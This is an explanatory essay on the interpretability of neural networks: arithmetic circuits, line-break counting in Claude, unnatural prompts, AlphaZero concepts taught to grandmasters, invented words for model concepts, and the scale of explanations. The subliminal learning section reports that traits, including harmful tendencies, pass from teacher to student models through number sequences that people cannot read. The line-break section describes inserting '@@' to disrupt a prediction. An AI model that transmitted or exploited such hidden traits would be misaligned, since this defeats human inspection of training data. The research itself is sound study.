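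The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active in texts that contain no sums. One such text was a list of references that included an article from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes are numbered by year, starting with volume 1 in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model predicted 1998. A person could work out the year this way, but hardly anyone would think to.

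### Many small rules or a few circles

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four open models and concluded that they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". In Llama 3 8B, 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough for most of the model's performance on any one operation, such as subtraction. Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. For 226 − 68, one neuron fires because the answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. If another neuron does the same for answers that end in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 have their scores raised by both, and a few more rules can raise 158 above the other two.

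Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the neurons to rules of this sort. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell by less. The model still solved many of the problems the rule applied to because other rules also supported the answer. In Pythia, the rules built up gradually during training, with no sign of a different method before them. The clock-arithmetic network, by contrast, memorised answers before it found its general method.

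Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked at two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia, and at Llama 3.1 8B. What they found looks much more like an algorithm. In their account, the part of the residual stream that stores a number *a* is a fixed matrix times nine quantities:

*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The number therefore has a position on a straight line and on four circles. A line and a circle together make a helix, like a coiled spring. To add two numbers, the model combines their angles on each circle, much as the clock-arithmetic network does. For 36 + 59, with positions given as fractions of a turn:

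| Circle | 36 | 59 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T* = 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | The answer is odd |
| *T* = 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| *T* = 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | It ends in 5 |
| *T* = 100 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.95 | Its last two digits are 95 |

The circle with *T* = 100 would nearly be enough if the model could read it exactly, but 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle with *T* = 10. The straight line separates 95 from 195, which share the same point on both circles. As in Claude, one part gives the rough size and another gives the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that ordinary decimal notation is similar, since its last digit also repeats every ten numbers.

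To test the account, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model the wrong first number, then replaced its internal state at that number with one built from the nine quantities for the right number. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the model's real state. A state rebuilt from nine directions chosen only to capture as much variation as possible raised it by 6.1. The helix is therefore a good description of what the model uses for addition, but it did worse than those generic directions on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. Kantamneni and Tegmark also couldn't isolate the step that combines the two angles, which is central to the method.

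The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. If the residual stream contains the position of a sum *s* on the circle with *T* = 10, a neuron's weighted sum of the stream can be

cos(2π(*s* − 5)/10)

A neuron that reads the circle with *T* = 10 can have an input of 1 for sums that end in 5 and 0.81 for sums that end in 4 or 6. With a threshold of 0.9, it fires only for sums that end in 5, so a plot of its activity will show a rule about last digits. A neuron that reads the circle with *T* = 100 in the same way will seem to have a rule about a range. The rules may be what the circles look like to someone who studies one neuron at a time. *Arithmetic in the Wild* supports this, because it found that a small number of Llama's neurons do the adding and that they fall into groups by the period of the circle they respond to.

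Researchers still disagree about whether the whole process should be called an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues found that the rules have gaps. For instance, a neuron that fires for most even numbers may not fire for 226. When a model got a problem wrong, it usually had plenty of relevant rules, but their combined effect didn't boost the right answer enough. An exact calculation with circles wouldn't have such gaps, and GPT-J gets only 80.5% of two-digit additions right. I think the helix better describes how these models store numbers, and the rules better describe how unevenly they use them.

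Some models may also carry digits when they add. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites a study of a model with seven billion weights in which certain attention heads pass the carry along. *Close enough?* (2026) describes work on ten-digit sums in which errors tend to be off by one because noise pushes an internal carry signal over the boundary between two digits.

Some of the strangeness of models' arithmetic also comes from how their tokenizers split numbers. Llama 3 reads any number up to 999 as a single token, so it can't line up the digits in columns as a child does. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch. Circles appeared when an answer took several tokens, which required the model to calculate each one modulo 1,000. When an answer took one token, whether circles appeared depended on the training procedure.

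### Counting characters on a curve

Old emails, court rulings and scanned articles often have lines of limited width. Someone writing by hand can see when a line is nearly full, but a model receives a list of tokens with no lengths attached. To predict a line break, it has to work out how many characters are already on the line, how wide the lines are and how long the next word will be. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku stores and compares these familiar quantities in an unfamiliar way.

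In the main example, each line holds up to 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

The model first estimates the number of characters since the last line break. Attention heads in the first layer multiply the number of tokens since the break by the typical length of a token (about four characters), then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter. Each head's estimate is crude, but five heads together predict the count with an *R*² of 0.93, and heads in the second layer refine the estimate.

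The model's average states for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a curve that twists through six dimensions, so the model doesn't store the result as a single number that goes up and down. A straight line would be a poor choice because neighbouring counts have to be far enough apart to be told apart despite noise, which would put 150 very far out. On the curve, all the counts can be at about the same distance from the centre.

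The curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the width of the line. An attention head compares two things by multiplying their entries and adding up the results. If the count *i* and the width *k* were single numbers, the head would get something like *i* × *k*, which just grows with both and doesn't show when the line is nearly full. If they are angles *θ*ᵢ and *θ*ₖ on a circle (a simplification of the real curve), the head can rotate one of them by a fixed amount *δ* and get

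cos(*θ*ₖ − *θ*ᵢ − *δ*)

To judge whether the next word fits on a line, the model uses attention heads that each respond most strongly when a certain number of characters remain, whatever the line's width. One head alone would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17, so the model combines several that peak at different numbers. It stores the remaining space and the length of the next word in directions that are nearly at right angles, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

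Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by changing the model's count inside the six dimensions, which changed whether it predicted a line break. They also used the account to construct an illusion that causes a new kind of error, so the account is probably at least partly right. Some of the attention heads that attend to the last line break also attend to "@@", a marker in records of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew their attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 pairs of characters the researchers tried had only a moderate effect, and the pairs that drew away the most attention tended to disrupt the prediction most.

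At first, the researchers used only probes and interventions, and they later realised that they had been probing for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of the token's position and the line's width. They made progress only after a method related to the sparse autoencoder gave them features to start from. A linear probe for the count reaches an *R*² of 0.985, so even the right probe could have left them believing that the model represents the count along a straight line.

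Other work suggests that models besides Claude form such a curve. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* trained a small transformer to break lines at a fixed width, and a similar curve formed just as the model became good at the task. Removing the part of the state where the curve would form made no difference early in training, but did more and more damage as training went on. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks.

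### Knowing that bananas are yellow

In January 2026, MIT Technology Review reported a stranger finding from Anthropic. One part of Claude supplies the fact that bananas are yellow, and another classifies the statement "bananas are yellow" as true. TechSpot's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* describes the same finding as a contrast between the claims that bananas are yellow and that they are red. The two accounts differ, and press reports deserve less weight than the papers on arithmetic.

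A model might need separate mechanisms for stating a fact and for judging whether a statement is true. To complete "Bananas are", it has to find a colour that goes with a fruit. To judge a finished sentence, it has to check whether the fruit and the colour in the text belong together. People have something similar, since they can often recognise a name that they couldn't recall. But we expect a person who says that bananas are yellow to agree that this is true, because we think of both answers as coming from one belief. If a model has separate mechanisms, one can be wrong while the other is right, so a probe that reads whether the model judges a statement to be true may be a poor guide to what the model will say unprompted.

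### Prompts that look like nonsense

Addition, line breaks and bananas all involve quantities people know. Better candidates for variables that people lack come from inputs that affect a network but look meaningless to people.

The best-known precedent comes from image recognition. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to photographs so that a trained network mistook a dog for a cat, for example. They labelled the altered dog "cat" and trained a new network only on pictures altered and mislabelled in this way. The new network could recognise ordinary cats fairly well, so the tiny changes must have contained patterns that correlate with cats, even though people don't use them. Ilyas and colleagues called such patterns non-robust features, because a small change to the picture can reverse them.

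Melamed and McCabe (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, found that an automatic search can often replace an ordinary prompt with one that people can't understand but that makes a model behave much the same. These prompts also work on models that the search didn't use.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested how much meaning such texts carry. Their search starts with a sentence *S*, shuffles its words and inserts exclamation marks. It then changes one token at a time to find the string *x* that maximises

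Σ log *P*(*S* | *x*)

where the sum is over two small models and the tasks that ask them to recover *S* from *x*. Duan and colleagues gave the resulting strings to these models and to five others, including GPT-4o, and asked questions in plain English about the content. Some questions were about invented facts, so the models couldn't answer from memory, and others were simple maths problems. The table gives the average share of correct answers:

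| Models and questions | Original text | Shuffled words | Search result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two search models, facts | 93% | 48% | 90% |
| Five other models, facts | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Two search models, maths | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Five other models, maths | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The strings' good results on other models show that the search didn't just exploit quirks of the two models it used. The strings are also partly readable. One stands for a sentence saying that the share price of a company called GoldMine rose by 20% in a week. It contains "stock", "price", "last", "20%" and the company's name, among scraps of German and code. A person could guess most of the sentence, but not whether the price rose or fell, because "increased" is missing. Duan and colleagues conclude that models filter out the noise and work out the meaning from the remaining words. According to *Evil twins are not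 that evil* (2024), earlier research found that the machine-made prompts that transfer best between models contain more English words.

This explains much of the effect, but not all of it. The shuffled version contains every word of the original and still does far worse than the search result, so some of the apparent noise in the search result must help. It might convey word order, or stand in for missing words in a way that several models share. Nobody seems to have fully explained what each part of it does.

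Duan and colleagues also trained models on 1,000 instructions rewritten in this way, and the models did about as well as those trained on the originals. The answers were still in plain English, which weakens this evidence. On one test of common sense, Llama 3 8B scored 58% after training with the rewritten instructions, 53% with the originals and 60% with no instructions.

### Traits that pass through numbers

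The strangest candidate is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In the experiment, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains it, researchers tell a language model, the teacher, to love cats and then have it continue random sequences of numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format. They then train a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" more often than it did before training.

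The effect can be large. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), students named a cat in 42% of their answers about an animal they loved, compared with 8% for the original model. But students don't always pick up the teacher's preference. When the teacher was told to hate cats, its students still named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) notes that harmful tendencies can also pass from teacher to student.

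The conditions are narrow. The teacher and the student have to start from the same model. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, and in the Qwen model it depended on how they trained the student. They used a common shortcut called LoRA, which leaves the original weights *W*₀ alone and adds a small correction:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

Here *α* sets the size of the correction and the rank *r* limits how many independent directions it can use. The original model named wolves 8.9% of the time, while the student named them 1% of the time at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. Training all the weights made the effect vanish. The effect also depended on the standard opening used in training ("You are Qwen"). The rank-32 student named wolves 50% of the time with that opening but only 13% without it. Nief and colleagues call the whole phenomenon a fragile artifact, but Cloud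 and colleagues also found it in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't publish how it trains models for its customers.

Researchers have proposed several explanations that fit together fairly well. One is that tokens are entangled. A model's vocabulary has far more tokens than its final state has numbers, so the lists of numbers used to score the tokens overlap. If the state shifts towards "owl", the scores of some unrelated tokens, such as "087", rise too. A teacher that prefers owls will therefore write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learns to write "087" shifts towards "owl". Separately trained models have different overlaps, which would explain why the teacher and student need a common starting point.

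*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a more general account. The teacher's instruction acts much like a fixed direction added to its activations, and training on the teacher's output installs a similar direction in the student, even when the student's answers don't change. Amjith and colleagues found further support in a model that also handles images. When they added the student's average change on text to the original model, its representations of unrelated pictures moved towards the trait about twice as far as the student's had. Some details are still disputed, and *Subliminal Steering* cites conflicting papers on whether the effect requires certain training procedures.

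A person who reads the numbers cannot detect the owl trait in them, even though the trait is a human concept. Amjith and colleagues recovered such traits by translating the changes in a student's weights into words. This worked for nearly every student, across 35 traits that included animals, colours and household objects. People don't know the link between "owl" and "087", which is an accident of one model's weights. A list of such links would let people understand the numbers but would not teach them anything about owls.

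### Which of these are alien?

The cases differ in what is unfamiliar about them and in how well researchers understand them:

| Case | What is unfamiliar | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | The algorithm | Good, but with a gap where the angles combine |
| Line breaks | The algorithm, including how it stores the count | Good for most steps |
| Facts and truth | The algorithm | A rough outline |
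| Non-robust image features | The variables | Known to be useful, mostly without names |
| Nonsense prompts | The way the text encodes its meaning, and perhaps some variables | Partial |
| Subliminal learning | The links between numbers and traits | Good in outline, with disputes about the conditions |

None of these cases is mainly a matter of too many steps to follow, but addition comes close. An explanation in terms of rules has to cover 3,200 neurons for each operation, while the helix needs only nine quantities per number. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar with line breaks, where the curve replaced many features and connections. They call the extra complexity of the longer description a "complexity tax". Some computations that look too long to follow may have a simpler description that nobody has found yet.

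None of the well-explained cases is alien in the strict sense of being impossible for people to understand. Several had looked baffling at first, so a strange appearance is weak evidence that people can't understand a computation. But the unexplained cases may differ, since a truly alien computation would never be among the explained ones. Researchers would still be working on it or would have given up. As with the human variables, researchers also mostly chose tasks whose quantities they could name, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that their geometric approach becomes difficult for concepts that nobody knows how to measure.

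Non-robust features are the best evidence here that networks use variables people lack, but they come from image recognition. For language models, the unexplained neurons in arithmetic may deserve more attention. Nikankin and colleagues couldn't match 9% of the important neurons, nearly 300 for each operation, to any rule, and those they inspected had no clear pattern. Some may follow ordinary rules missing from the researchers' list, which consisted of patterns people could recognise by eye.

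## Can people learn a model's unfamiliar concepts?

The arithmetic neurons that fit no rule on the researchers' list may stand for concepts that people lack, but people often learn new concepts. The direct way to test whether they can learn a machine's is to extract an unfamiliar one and try to teach it to someone. The most thorough attempt so far comes from chess, where a machine can beat every human player without having learned from people.

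### A chess player with no human teachers

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses these estimates to explore how the game might continue. A language model may pick up human concepts simply because people wrote its training text, but AlphaZero was not trained on human games, so any human concepts inside it must have come from chess itself.

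McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used linear probes to look for a wide range of concepts from chess theory. They could predict many of these more accurately from the network's inner layers than from its input, which suggests that the network had partly computed them. The concepts developed in a very similar way in a second training run. Early in training, AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning depended mainly on which pieces each side had left. King safety and mobility became important only later.

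These probes show only correlation, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), pushing AlphaZero's activations towards a human strategic concept could help it solve more puzzles on that theme, which showed that it can also use such concepts. This is good evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, since a machine arrived at many of the same concepts as humans just by playing chess. But the probes recovered the human concepts incompletely, and AlphaZero could also have concepts that no chess player has thought of.

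### Teaching grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the published version of that work, searched for such concepts. They assumed that a concept is a direction *v* in the network's activations, and that AlphaZero prefers one plan to another because the plan contains more of some concept. Let *z*ₜ⁺ be the activations after *t* moves of the preferred line of play, and *z*ₜ⁻ the activations after *t* moves of a worse one. The method looks for the *v* that minimises

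‖*v*‖₁, subject to *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every *t*

Here ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries, and keeping it small leaves most of them at zero. All zeros would satisfy the formula as printed, so a working search also has to require some gap between the two sides. If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. The search does not require anyone to name the concept in advance.

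A direction found this way may represent an idea people already know, or may fit only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore applied two filters. First, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and checked whether it improved more on the rest than a student trained on random positions. Second, they kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from activations in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games.

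The first filter removed 97.6% of the concepts, and the second removed 27.1% of the remainder, so about 17 in every 1,000 survived. If AlphaZero has concepts that can't be taught through examples, the first filter would have removed them before any person saw them. Schut and colleagues attribute the 97.6% loss to the 20% limit, which presumably excluded many concepts that earlier versions already had, so the figure isn't an estimate of how many concepts are unteachable.

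Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held a world title. Each player tried four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, without any description of the concepts, and tried new puzzles. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

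| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but that average across eight gains, three ties and two losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3, so the result is less certain than they report. They call the study a proof of concept. Scores may also have risen because the second set of puzzles was easier, or because the first set prompted the players to look for strange moves in general. A control group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have helped test these explanations, as a similar control did for the student network.

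In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king weaker, although the detour seems to waste a move. In one continuation, the weakened king lets White give up the queen and still come out ahead. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepares to push one of the pawns in front of its own king. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept and two of the four later ones.

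Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a piece are old ideas. The unfamiliar part seems to be when AlphaZero uses them. Schut and colleagues' explanation is that it never learned human rules of thumb about material and king safety. They admit that it isn't obvious exactly what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster may therefore have learned to use a concept that nobody can yet define, much as chess players learn other patterns from examples.

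A failure is harder to interpret. In the first round of puzzles for another concept, one player found AlphaZero's move. In the second round, the same player rejected AlphaZero's choice because Black seemed able to keep an extra pawn. The concept might be beyond people, or four examples and a limited time to study them might have been too little to teach it.

### Measuring whether people have learned

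*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a standard for this kind of teaching. A machine learner is "ultra-strong" if it can teach people what it has learned and measurably improve their performance. People's opinion of an explanation is a poor substitute for measuring their performance. In a study in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), participants worked on electrical circuits to learn a strategy for choosing informative examples, then had to apply it in two related areas. Explanations generated with a language model didn't help them, even though these were rated higher for quality than concise explanations written by experts. The experts' explanations did help participants who had started out well.

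People can also pass a machine's discovery on to others who never learned from the machine directly. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025), generations of players learned a task from earlier players. People preferred to learn from machine players rather than human ones. This produced lasting lineages in which every human player in the last generation had learned, at least indirectly, from a machine in the first. People who learned the machines' strategies could also apply them to new versions of the task.

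### New words for a model's concepts

A chess teacher can point to a position on the board, but it is less clear how to point to a concept inside a language model. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should invent words for such concepts. They say a familiar label can mislead, because researchers who find a "sentiment" neuron will tend to assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them to check. They accept that existing words may be enough to describe any concept, but at great length, like having to describe a house every time one wants to mention it. Their argument therefore shows that new words would be very convenient, but it does not establish the title's claim that understanding is impossible without them.

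In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested a way of making such words. They added a new token to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and trained only the list of numbers that represents it. Each training example paired a question and a request for "a [new word] answer" with an answer. The answers all shared some property, such as being a single sentence. Nobody told the model what the property was, so the token got its meaning from the examples.

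They then asked the model to explain the word, either with synonyms or by answering a dozen open questions, which a stronger model summarised as a set of instructions. For the word trained on wrong answers, the model wrote that such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". To check an explanation, Hewitt and colleagues put it into the request in place of the word and calculated

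(score with the explanation − usual score) / (score of the training examples − usual score)

A result of 100% means that the explanation changes the model's answers as much as the training examples would suggest.

| Property of the answers | New word | Long explanation | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
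| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven properties | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long explanations recovered most of the effect, averaging 83%, or 78% if scores above 100% are capped at 100%. This may be partly due to the stronger model that wrote the summaries. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that for the "like" word, the stronger model based its summary on how often "like" appeared in the answers, not on the original model's descriptions of the word.

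One synonym for the single-sentence word was "lack", which worked even though it looked like a mistake. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and a similar request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. When asked for a "lack" tiramisu recipe, Gemma listed three ingredients and added "Repeat." Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. This one is unfamiliar but not alien, since anyone can quickly learn that "lack" makes these models terse, even if nobody knows why.

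"Lack" also shows a weakness in the test. The test measures whether an explanation works on a model, so an explanation could score 100% and mean nothing to a person. Natural language autoencoders have the same problem, because their explanations are also tested on a copy of the model. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing people instead. After discussing a concept with the model, a person would predict whether the concept applies to new examples. To test a new word, people could read the model's explanation of it and then pick out the answers that the word had produced.

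The larger limitation is that the researchers chose the concepts. "Flattering" and "short" were already English words, so the experiment shows only that a model can describe a human concept it has learned from examples, which is different from describing one of its own. In another experiment, Hewitt and colleagues came closer to testing an unfamiliar concept by training a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than a reference answer, a property with no everyday name. The word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when Gemma was given five examples instead. This experiment tested whether the word could control the model but did not test whether anyone could learn its meaning.

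A harder test would start from something people can't read, such as the number sequences that pass on a preference for owls. Hewitt and colleagues suggest training new words on such data in future work. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* says that nobody yet knows when models can explain what they have learned from data, and that they may do worse when the concept is less closely tied to particular words. In the 2025 experiments, the model could read the new word but not write it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also trains the numbers used to score the word as a possible next token, which a model would need to write the word itself.

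### Is everything explainable to people?

The chess and language experiments each cover a handful of concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, is much more general. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of any intelligence that contains "implicit explanatory knowledge" and belongs to a suitable "explanatory complexity class". The weak form is that they can understand most of it. Neither form requires people to have the concepts already, or to find the explanations without help.

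Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer an analogy from the physicist David Deutsch rather than a proof. A laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory, because both are universal computers. Perhaps minds can be universal in a similar way, so that a mind above some threshold can understand any other mind in its class. If people are above the threshold, a more capable machine might think faster and remember more, but people could still understand any thought it had.

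The analogy is weakest where it moves from running a program to understanding it. A person with enough paper could run a language model by hand. Llama 3.1 8B needs roughly eight billion multiplications per token, so at one a second, each token would take about 250 years. The person would then know the next token but might have no idea why the model produced it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a complete record of the calculation always exists, and even proves that the network gives this output for this input, but that it is seldom a good explanation. Universal computation guarantees this record, but the principle also requires a much shorter account that a person can grasp, and nothing in the theory of computation guarantees that one exists.

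Another difficulty is that the "class" is undefined. The principle is true by definition if the class contains only minds that people can understand, and probably false if it contains every possible program, because some programs have no shorter description and no pattern to find. The requirement of explanatory knowledge is meant to exclude networks that have only memorised noise. Whether the principle is informative about language models depends on how broad the class is between these extremes, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave to future work.

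People might still be able to learn a concept that looks alien today by first learning the concepts that lead up to it. Schut and colleagues chose top grandmasters because of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that learners have a zone of things they can't do alone but can do with help. Each new concept can move that zone. A beginner could have learned little from AlphaZero's queen sacrifice, but could learn more from it after becoming a grandmaster.

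Ten steps are feasible, but a million may not be, because people forget things and have limited lifespans. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that the length of a good explanation should grow more slowly than the number of weights in the network. This limit still allows very long explanations. If the number of words grew as the number of weights to the power 0.9, explaining a model with eight billion weights would take about 800 million words, or six years of reading day and night. Notebooks and software can store what a reader forgets, but they can't show the reader how the parts fit together.

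A test modeled on the chess study could provide evidence against the principle. Researchers could give people and a student network the same examples of a concept, without filtering out concepts that are hard to teach, and then give the people explanations and tools as well. If the network kept improving while the people stopped improving no matter how long the lessons continued, the concept would be a serious candidate for an alien concept. Schut and colleagues ended their lessons far too early to tell, and nobody seems to have run such a test on a language model's own concepts.

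The weak principle is easier to believe but may be less useful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that "most" could mean most of the variation in a network's behaviour. A model could meet that standard even if the rest included the one concept an auditor needed to find.

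## Can many understandable steps add up to something nobody understands?

Even if people could learn every concept a model uses, with a name and a short definition for each variable, they might still fail to understand the model because it combines so many variables at once. It's easy to follow the steps from Dallas to its state, Texas, and then to the state capital, Austin, but nobody can keep 200,000 steps that simple in mind. This problem would arise even if the model used only simple, familiar human concepts.

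### Understanding each part and running the whole

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. A model is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. "Reasonable" is subjective, but human abilities are limited enough that people can disagree about it by only a few orders of magnitude.

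A medical decision tree can be too large to understand as a whole even if each question is plain, such as whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150. A tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions has about a million of them, and reading them all at ten seconds each would take four months nonstop. A single patient needs only 20 answers, so Lipton distinguished the size of a model from the length of one run. A doctor could easily check one diagnosis from this tree without knowing how it diagnoses patients in general. Lipton concluded that rule lists and decision trees aren't automatically interpretable, and that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a deep tree.

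Explaining the parts one at a time is also harder than it sounds. In a simple model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model's inputs also identify people who are old, very young or have weak immune systems. Someone who looks only at that weight could easily draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

John Wentworth made a related point about models built from logic or probabilities in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. In a textbook example, the season influences both rain and a garden sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The labels make the model look easy to understand, but the calculations would work equally well with random strings in their place. A reader would then have to find out what each variable stood for, as researchers must with an unlabelled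 neuron.

In a review of the post, Steven Byrnes agreed with the main point but thought the title too strong because it leaves out scale. A method that solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters is easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000, but if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in practice. Byrnes expects that a probabilistic model with human-level abilities would need billions of nodes and connections learned from data, and so would also be a "giant inscrutable mess".

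Even if Wentworth is right about all the labels, Byrnes's point about scale remains. Game engines and epidemic simulators are also too large for any one person to understand, yet people build and repair them. Their developers divided them into modules, documented what each module does, and kept the connections between modules few. Training doesn't require a neural network to be organized this way.

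### Thirty-three days for one token

In November 2026 inneratom-ai measured how the number of neurons a model needs changes with its size. The study covered 23 open models and kept only the most active neurons at each token, as many as it took to hold the rise in prediction loss to 2.9%. As the models in a family got larger, they needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number still rose, because the total grew 36-fold:

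| Family | Weights | Neurons needed per token | Reading time for the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 33 days |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 22 days |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 12 days |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 20 days |

The reading times are for a single token and are based on someone reading without stopping, at ten seconds per neuron. They leave out attention and the connections between neurons, which far outnumber the neurons.

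Across the Gemma family, the explanation needs twenty times as many neurons when the model has a hundred times as many weights. If that trend continued, another hundredfold increase in weights would bring the explanation to nearly six million neurons per token, which would take almost two years to read. This extrapolation is crude because many very large models use only some of their weights at each token. Size is also not the only factor. The smallest Granite model needs more neurons than the largest OLMo model, though it has less than a third as many weights, so a different design or training procedure might shorten the explanation.

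The reading times are also overestimates in one way, because a neuron for Texas can be active at many tokens, but a reader has to learn what it does only once. Learning all 1.3 million or so neurons in the largest Gemma model would take about five months at the same pace. After that, the difficulty would be remembering them and working out what they do together.

### When small errors accumulate

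Descriptions can also be wrong. If each one is right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance that all *n* are right is

*pⁿ*

With *p* = 0.99, a hundred descriptions are all correct 37% of the time, and three hundred only 5% of the time. A 90% chance of getting all 286,000 correct requires an error rate of at most about one in 2.7 million.

Even 99% may be too high. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they plotted each feature's activity for every possible sum and found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based only on examples of text. For example, they had labeled one feature as representing sums ending in 5, when it represented adding a 6 to a 9. Most concepts can't be checked this way because nobody can plot every case.

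The formula assumes that the errors are independent, and they probably aren't. If the same person or model writes all the descriptions, a misunderstanding about legal language may make hundreds of them wrong and leave the rest unaffected. For a given error rate, this clustering makes it more likely that everything is right. It also makes errors harder to notice, because the wrong descriptions will agree with one another.

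The formula also assumes that one wrong description ruins the explanation. But neurons often work in parallel, as the overlapping rules for arithmetic do. If a hundred neurons contribute equally to an answer and the majority determines it, wrong descriptions of two of them hardly matter.

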